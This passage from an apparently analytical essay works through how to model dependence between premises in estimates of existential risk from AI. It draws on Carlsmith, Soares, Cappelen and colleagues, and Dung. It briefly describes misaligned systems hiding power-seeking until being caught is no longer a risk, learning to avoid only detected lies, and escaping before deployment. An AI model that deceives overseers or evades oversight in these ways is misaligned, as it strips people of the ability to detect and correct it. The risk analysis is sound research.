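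| Procedures | Do different people and institutions decide each outcome? | No. The same companies and governments matter for both. |
| Training | Would people be better prepared the second time? | Probably, after so much damage. |
| Environment | Do different outside pressures affect each premise? | No. Competition affects both. |
| Testing | Can researchers look for the shared weakness in advance? | Partly. Results from current models may not hold for stronger ones. |

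The same questions give an analyst little reason to use one draw to determine both premise 1, that advanced systems become affordable, and premise 6, that permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Premise 1 is about technology and cost, while premise 6 is largely about ethics.

Adding up the answers would repeat the standard's mistake of giving points without a basis. It would also treat every shared factor as equally important, when one important "no" can outweigh several minor ones. In O'Connor and Mosleh's example of three pumps, pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a room, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. With their illustrative data, the shared fraction is 3.9% for pumps 1 and 2 and 0.1% for pumps 1 and 3, a ratio of about 37 (own calculation).

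The answers are more useful for deciding which premises the draw should cover and whether β belongs near the top or bottom of a range. A question that doesn't apply to a pair should drop out. The 70-question scheme instead counts "not applicable" as a "yes", which lowers β without any added protection.

### Testing a β by what it implies

Few people have an intuition about whether β should be 0.1 or 0.2, but they may have a view on what they would believe after several premises had come true. Under the joint draw, each β implies a level for that belief, which the table shows for five premises at 50% each (own calculation).

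| β | Next premise, after one is true | After two | After four | Chance that a single draw is at work, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 55% | 65% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 59% | 74% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 67% | 83% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 73% | 89% | 77% |

For any other chain, the probability of the last premise given the earlier ones is the joint-draw probability of all the premises divided by the joint-draw probability of all but the last. An analyst who finds the result implausible should change β. For example, a β of 0.3 is too high for someone who would still give the fifth premise only 70% after the first four had come true.

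The calculation also works in reverse. If c is the probability the analyst would give the fifth premise after the other four, then for this chain

β = (2c − 1) / (15 − 14c)

An answer of 60% gives β = 0.03, 70% gives 0.08, 80% gives 0.16 and 90% gives 0.33 (own calculation).

Two such questions can show that the joint draw is the wrong model. Suppose an analyst would raise the probability of another premise from 50% to 60% after learning that one premise is true, and to 71% after learning that four are. The first answer implies β = 0.2, but the second implies about 0.08. The copying model fits both answers if each premise separately has about a 45% chance of following a shared state. It gives a 10% probability that all five premises are true, compared with 12.5% for the joint draw at β = 0.2 and about 7% at β = 0.08 (own calculation).

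The test requires people to imagine several premises coming true, which people who write premise chains may already do badly. If they update too little on what they imagine, the β they find credible will be too low. The test is better for spotting extreme values of β than for choosing between 0.1 and 0.15.

### What works when asking experts

Research on eliciting dependence gives a further reason for caution. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments comparing six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities go together. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method, and it avoided the mathematically inconsistent answers that some other methods produced.

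Conditional probabilities did much worse. In training slides on expert judgement, Werner, Hanea and Morales give a typical wording, in which the expert supposes that one quantity is above their median estimate and then says how likely the other is to be above its own median. They report that this form was among the worst performers in the experiments. Each event has a probability of 50% by itself, so the question closely resembles one about two premises at 50%.

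The analyst can start by asking the expert directly how closely two premises are linked, then use the implied conditional probability as a check. If the premises are equally likely, the expert can state their correlation, which equals β in the joint draw. If they are not, the analyst should ask for a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means linked as closely as their probabilities allow. That number is also β. An expert who finds the implied conditional probability incredible should reconsider both answers.

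The guide *Eliciting multivariate uncertainty* puts choosing the question and training the experts before the elicitation, and includes methods for breaking a problem into parts. For premises, this means agreeing on the shared condition and completing the checklist before asking for a number. Nobody has shown that the direct question is also the most accurate one for AI premises because, unlike in the experiments, there is no correct value to compare people's answers with.

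### Which range to use

The right range depends on what the author's percentages mean.

| The percentages are | Correction | Values to test, besides 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Joint draw over the premises that share a condition | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Conditional, but updated too little | Raise the later premises by the human-error rule | 1/20 to 1/7 |
| Carefully conditional | None | None |

For unconditional percentages, the range of β from 0.05 to 0.2 is a judgement. To see what it means in practice, suppose a shared condition has a 50% chance of holding, and each of five premises has a 50% probability overall but is more likely if the condition holds. The table shows which β gives the same probability for the whole chain (own calculation).

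| Probability of each premise without and with the condition | All five true | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 4.4% | 0.03 |
| 35% and 65% | 6.1% | 0.06 |
| 30% and 70% | 8.5% | 0.12 |
| 25% and 75% | 11.9% | 0.19 |
| 20% and 80% | 16.4% | 0.28 |
| 10% and 90% | 29.5% | 0.56 |

The working range therefore covers conditions that matter a good deal to every premise but don't come close to settling any of them. It also fits the surveys of forecasters, which support values from zero to about 0.2. The overlap with the field values for valves and detectors is a coincidence.

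The best argument for a value below 0.05 is that the joint draw rests on a very strong assumption, that one fact might settle the whole chain, including premises about economics and ethics. An analyst who can't name such a fact has little reason to give it even a 5% chance. The argument is even stronger for long chains, where the joint draw tends to overstate the total.

A value of 0.3 or more makes sense when two premises nearly repeat each other. For example, stages 2 and 3 in the chain by Bentham's Bulldog are the failure of ordinary training and the failure of more sophisticated alignment methods, each put at 30%. If both figures are unconditional, and the second should rise to 60% once ordinary training has failed, the β for that pair is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.43. Applying this β to only the pair gives a total of 5.2%, while applying it to the whole chain gives 14% (own calculation).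 A high β should therefore usually cover only a few premises.

If an author tried to condition each premise on the earlier ones but probably adjusted too little, the best remedy is to ask for new estimates. If that is impossible, the rule from human-error analysis can serve as a correction, moving the probability of each later premise a fraction of the way to 1. In the earlier two-state example, if an author had updated premises 4 and 5 only half as far as necessary, correcting them would take a fraction of about 0.12 (own calculation), which is between the rule's values for low dependence (1/20) and moderate dependence (1/7). Higher values need a specific reason, such as an author giving the same percentage with and without the earlier premises.

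Carefully estimated conditional percentages need no correction. An analyst who suspects a small remaining error can test a shared fraction of 1/20, but should not make the corrected figure the main result.

### The objection that β can produce any answer

Because β is a free parameter, an analyst who dislikes a total can adjust β to change it, but only within limits. With Carlsmith's six percentages, read as unconditional, the total cannot fall below 5.1% or rise above 40%. An analyst who wants 10% can get it by setting β to 0.14, which is well inside the working range. One who wants a lower figure can keep the same β and let the draw cover only premises 3 to 5, which gives 7.2% (own calculation).

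Leaving β out does not avoid the problem. Multiplying unconditional percentages sets β to zero, which is also a choice, and usually one that nobody has defended. The critic's point is a good reason to limit the analyst's freedom:

1. State whether the percentages are unconditional.
2. Name the shared condition and the premises it affects.
3. Choose the form of the mixture and a range for β, and write down the reasons before calculating any total.
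4. Check what the range implies for a late premise, and record any change to it.
5. Report the total at β = 0 and at both ends of the range.

It also helps if someone who hasn't seen the percentages completes the checklist, since they can't know how their answers will affect the total.

The analyst should then say which conclusions survive. The next table does this for Carlsmith's percentages, again read as unconditional (own calculation).

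| Conclusion | Draw over premises 3 to 5 | Draw over all six |
|---|---|---|
| The total is above 1% | any β | any β |
| The total is below 10% | β up to 0.33 | β up to 0.14 |
| The total is below 20% | any β | β up to 0.42 |
| The total is below 50% | any β | any β |

Readers can ignore β if they need to know only whether the risk exceeds 1%. To judge whether it is below 10%, they have to decide which premises the draw covers, and reporting a single figure without stating that decision would mislead them.

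### Reporting the result

A report on the same chain might read as follows (own calculation):

We treat Carlsmith's six percentages as unconditional, although he meant them to be conditional. If the premises are independent, the overall probability is 5.1%. We use a joint draw for premises 3 to 5 because we think all three depend on how hard alignment is and on how well the same companies and governments respond. We treat the other premises as independent. Before calculating the overall probability, we chose a range for β of 0.05 to 0.2, which gives 5.9% to 8.1%. At β = 0.2, learning that premises 3 and 4 are true would raise the probability of premise 5 from 40% to 57%. We find that credible, but not the rise to 76% that β = 0.5 would imply. Within our range for β, a joint draw over all six premises could raise the overall probability to 12%. Raising premise 5 alone from 40% to 60% would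 increase the independent result to 7.7%, so it is at least as important to check the individual percentages as β.

If the percentages are read as Carlsmith intended them, the report would give their product, 5.1%, as the main result. It would add that the total would be 5.7% to 6.7% if he had updated premises 4 and 5 too little by the amounts in the human-error rule.

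## Handling alternative routes and premises that pull against each other

In the calculations so far, a shared condition has almost always raised the probability of catastrophe, because catastrophe required every premise to be true and the condition changed all their probabilities in the same direction. A shared condition can lower the probability of catastrophe if any one of several failures is enough to cause it, or if the condition makes one premise more likely and another less likely.

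### When one failure is enough

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page from the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk model conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. It describes both as simplifying assumptions. Carlsmith's chain is conjunctive.

For a disjunctive case, suppose that any of five failures would cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability of 10%. If they are independent, none of them happens with probability 0.9⁵ = 59%, so at least one happens with probability 41%. In the joint-draw model, a single draw sometimes settles all five. They then happen together 10% of the time and otherwise not at all, which gives

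P(at least one) = β × (largest p) + (1 − β) × [1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

With β = 0.2, the risk is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.35, down from 41% to 35% (own calculation). The shared draw makes failures more likely to occur in the same futures, which leaves more futures with no failure. Since one failure is enough for a catastrophe, further failures in the same future don't add to the risk.

This correction is weaker than the one for a chain of premises. The formula never gives less than 1 − β times the risk calculated under independence, so β = 0.2 lowers the risk by less than a fifth, however many failures are on the list. The same β quadruples the combined probability of a chain of five premises at 50% each.

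Modelling dependence therefore can't correct an estimate that is too high because its author listed many routes and gave each a modest-sounding probability. Twenty routes at 10% each give a combined probability of 88% if they are independent, and still 72% with β = 0.2 (own calculation). This error is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and the remedy is again to recheck the individual percentages.

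### Soares's case that survival is the long chain

Nate Soares thinks the usual argument multiplies the wrong list. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which he posted under the name So8res, he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. His requirements fall into three groups:

- *The state of the world.* A workable plan for using AI to prevent disaster has to exist, and a leading developer has to accept it and have time to carry it out.
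- *Technical alignment.* Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an advanced system to study.
- *The developer itself.* Its managers have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

If survival depends on meeting several requirements, failing any one of them is enough for catastrophe. Positive dependence between the requirements makes it more likely that all of them are met, so it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

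Soares accepts this. He writes that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's competence, and that the chance of survival is therefore greater than the product of their individual probabilities. However many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the US government's early handling of Covid-19.

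The difficulty of alignment probably links his requirements too. If alignment is easy, a developer doesn't need years of lead time or a talent for spotting fake solutions, and therefore many of the ways to fail disappear together.

Soares gave a shorter example in his review of the report, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Suppose humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the alignment problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research culture is competent and alignment-conscious (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers were not his own and that he only wanted to show how such an argument feels. If the probabilities are treated as unconditional and β = 0.2, the chance of survival is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 28%. The risk falls from 77.5% to 72%, while the same β raises the total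 for Carlsmith's six premises from 5.1% to 12.1% (own calculation).

Multiplying probabilities lowers the estimate for whichever outcome requires a long list of conditions, and a shared draw partly offsets that effect. Here the shared draw narrows the gap between the two estimates from 72 to 60 percentage points. Most of the disagreement remains because it is about whether humanity needs everything on the list.

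Carlsmith objected to the example on this ground. He thought there was some chance that humanity could survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and some chance that a less competent research community could solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity survives 20% of the time when at least one requirement is missing, the chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38% without any shared draw (own calculation; the 20% is invented). That increase is about three times the effect of setting β to 0.2.

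It also seemed to him that how easy alignment is, how soon advanced AI arrives and how well civilisation responds are largely uncorrelated as facts about the world. The best link he could suggest between these requirements was a fact about people, such as whether Yudkowsky is right about things in general. On that view, β for a survival chain mostly measures uncertainty about whose judgement to trust.

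Rewording a chain of premises does not change the direction of the correction for dependence. Carlsmith's report includes a version that lists reasons why we might be fine and arrives at a 95% chance that we will be. As Soares pointed out, humanity survives in that version if any one of the reasons holds, so it is the same calculation as the 5% risk estimate, and dependence between the premises still raises the risk. The direction changes only if the argument uses a separate list of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive.

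### Survival stories that all have to fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but any one of their four stories is enough to save humanity:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
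- *Oversight:* people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster needs a path through the holes in every slice. Catastrophe happens only if all four stories fail, so dependence between the failures raises the risk, as it does for backup pumps. Their definition of "destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, and covers a few thousand years.

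Cappelen and colleagues make each probability conditional on the failure of the earlier stories and work through five outlooks. The last column shows the result of treating the same percentages as unconditional and setting β to 0.2 (own calculation).

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | With β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
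| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 15% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 52% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 70% |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴, own calculation).

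A shared cause raises the strong optimist's risk 200-fold, from 0.01% to 2%. Each of the four safeguards fails only one time in ten, so, as with reliable pumps, a shared cause is much more likely to defeat them all than separate failures are. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view because every survival story faces a serious challenge. A ban, for example, needs the whole world to agree, and oversight of increasingly powerful systems needs increasingly reliable tools. They call these challenges structurally independent, but some probably have a common source. A race between developers would make a ban harder and discourage spending on oversight, which Cappelen and colleagues expect to be expensive. So even someone unconvinced by the separate challenges has a reason to doubt the 0.01% estimate.

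They argue that it takes a good deal of confidence to get the risk below 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, alignment or oversight has to succeed in at least 75% of the remaining cases.

Leonard Dung replied in the same journal that the list of stories may be incomplete. Many superhuman systems might exist, most of them misaligned, and each might be too weak to take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, no human has caused an existential catastrophe so far because one person lacks the power and large groups find it hard to coordinate. Cappelen and colleagues count such cases as oversight, but Dung thinks they fit that story poorly.

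Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding an entry for "other survival stories". Dung replies that nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Because a missing survival story makes the risk look too high, he treats their method's estimate as an upper bound. An argument like Carlsmith's can miss ways for catastrophe to happen, so it gives a lower bound. He recommends using both methods and taking any conflict between them as a sign that at least one estimate is wrong.

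This is a good test, but the upper bound is reliable only if it accounts for dependence. A moderate optimist who multiplied unconditional percentages would report an upper bound of 6.25% when the right figure might be 15%. The strong optimist's 0.01% fails the test because it is far below Carlsmith's 5.1%, even though it covers thousands of years and Carlsmith's figure stops at 2070. Dependence alone would close that gap only if β were about 0.5 (own calculation, ignoring differences in how they define catastrophe).

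### Failures that provoke a response

Cappelen and colleagues also describe a case in which one safeguard weakens another. In their example, a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They conclude that some safety work should go into "accident leveraging", or using accidents and near-accidents to win a ban. They don't claim that people should let any particular accident happen.

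Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 could pull against each other in the same way. He finds it plausible that failures will grow more severe, from stolen money to seized infrastructure, while people still contain each one. A frightening failure could then lead to global restrictions that had seemed out of the question. But he also warns that a misaligned system may behave well long after deployment, because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect.

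One condition that affects premises 4 and 5 in opposite ways is whether failures show themselves while the systems are still fairly weak. If they do, the damage has more time to add up to $1 trillion (premise 4), but people have more chance to respond before humanity loses power (premise 5). The figures below are invented, but they average to Carlsmith's credences.

| Premise | Failures show early (50%) | Failures stay hidden (50%) | Average |
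|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 25% | 55% | 40% |

Both premises are true with probability 0.5 × (0.85 × 0.25) + 0.5 × (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.23, compared with 0.26 if they are independent. Multiplying by the probabilities of the other four premises gives 4.5% for the whole chain, down from 5.1% (own calculation). The analyst needs a two-state model to get this reduction, because the joint draw never gives less than the independent product.

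A condition like this usually operates alongside others. The earlier two-state example, in which alignment was very hard with probability 40%, raised the chain's probability to 7.6%. Suppose early failures also raise premise 4 by 20 points and lower premise 5 by 15, and hidden failures do the reverse. The total is then 7.0% (own calculation), so the opposing shifts offset only about a quarter of the earlier increase. The shifts can't be much larger, because they already make premise 4 certain when alignment is very hard and failures show early.

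Even the direction of the dependence is debatable. If people respond to early warnings before the damage reaches $1 trillion, visible failures make both premises 4 and 5 less likely, so the dependence is positive again.

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. Soares gave Covid-19 as an example of a wasted one. He called it a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage. He imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone stops it, and thought this could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares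 agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought an AI was very unlikely to be capable of that much harm and no more.

An analyst can ask whether learning that premise 4 is true would raise or lower their estimate for premise 5. In the table above, it lowers the estimate from 40% to 35% (own calculation). For someone who agrees with Soares, it raises the estimate to near certainty. A conditional percentage for premise 5, like Carlsmith's, should already include this change.

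### Routes outside the chain

Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower bound, because catastrophe can happen even if some of the six premises are false. A dangerous system might escape before anyone chooses to deploy it. Someone might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that doesn't meet his definition of APS might still seek power. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. In his replies to Soares, he also mentioned cases where alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway, and said he didn't think these scenarios came close to making up half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

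The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(catastrophe, with at least one premise false)

β changes only the first part. If catastrophe follows 3% of the time when the chain fails, Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 8.0%. A β of 0.1 with no outside routes gives 8.6%, and both changes together give 11.4% (own calculation, with an invented 3%). The two corrections look alike in the total, so an analyst could easily raise β to make up for missing routes. That would give a wrong answer as soon as someone revised a premise. If alignment turned out to be easy, for instance, the chain's probability would collapse, but the risk from deliberate misuse would remain.

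In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate existential outcomes that involve a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence as institutions hand over more decisions to AI. Leaving out the second kind amounts to assuming its probability is zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four mechanisms: autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. These can occur together and are not assumed to be independent, since competition can weaken safeguards, an organisational failure can give a system more access than it should have, and a misuser may rely on an autonomous system. Adding up their probabilities would therefore count some futures more than once. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers and leave the rule for combining the probabilities as a placeholder.

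When the probabilities are small, the overlap between routes matters little. Bentham's Bulldog gives 2.6% for misaligned AI and 8% for other AI catastrophes. The total is 10.6% if the two never happen together, 10.4% if they are independent, and 8% if the first always comes with the second. Dependence inside his five-stage chain matters more. Setting β = 0.2 within the chain, while keeping the two routes independent, raises the total from 10.4% to 15% (own calculation).

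### A procedure for mixed arguments

An argument may contain several routes to catastrophe, each with its own premises, and one condition may affect all the premises. This shared condition raises the probability of each route, but also makes the routes more likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose there are two routes, and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Every premise has a 70% probability if alignment is hard and 30% if it is easy. The table gives the probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe (own calculation).

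| Premises in each route | All independent | Condition shared within each route only | Condition shared by both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 2 | 44% | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | 23% | 34% | 31% |

The shared condition lowers the risk when each route has one premise, hardly changes it with two, and raises it by a third with three. Since the net effect can go either way, an analyst should calculate it instead of applying a standard correction:

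1. Write out each route as its own chain, and check whether its percentages are conditional. If they are, get new estimates for each state of the condition before step 4.
2. Name the shared condition. For each premise, note whether the condition makes it more likely, less likely or neither.
3. Give every premise a probability in each state of the condition, and check that the average matches its unconditional probability.
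4. Within each state, multiply along each route, then calculate the chance that at least one route succeeds as one minus the product of their chances of failing.
5. Average the results over the states, using the probability of each state as its weight.
6. Estimate the probability of catastrophe by routes not on the list, and report it on a separate line.
7. Estimate the risk again from a list of ways to survive. If that figure is lower than the one from step 5, look for the mistake before reporting either.
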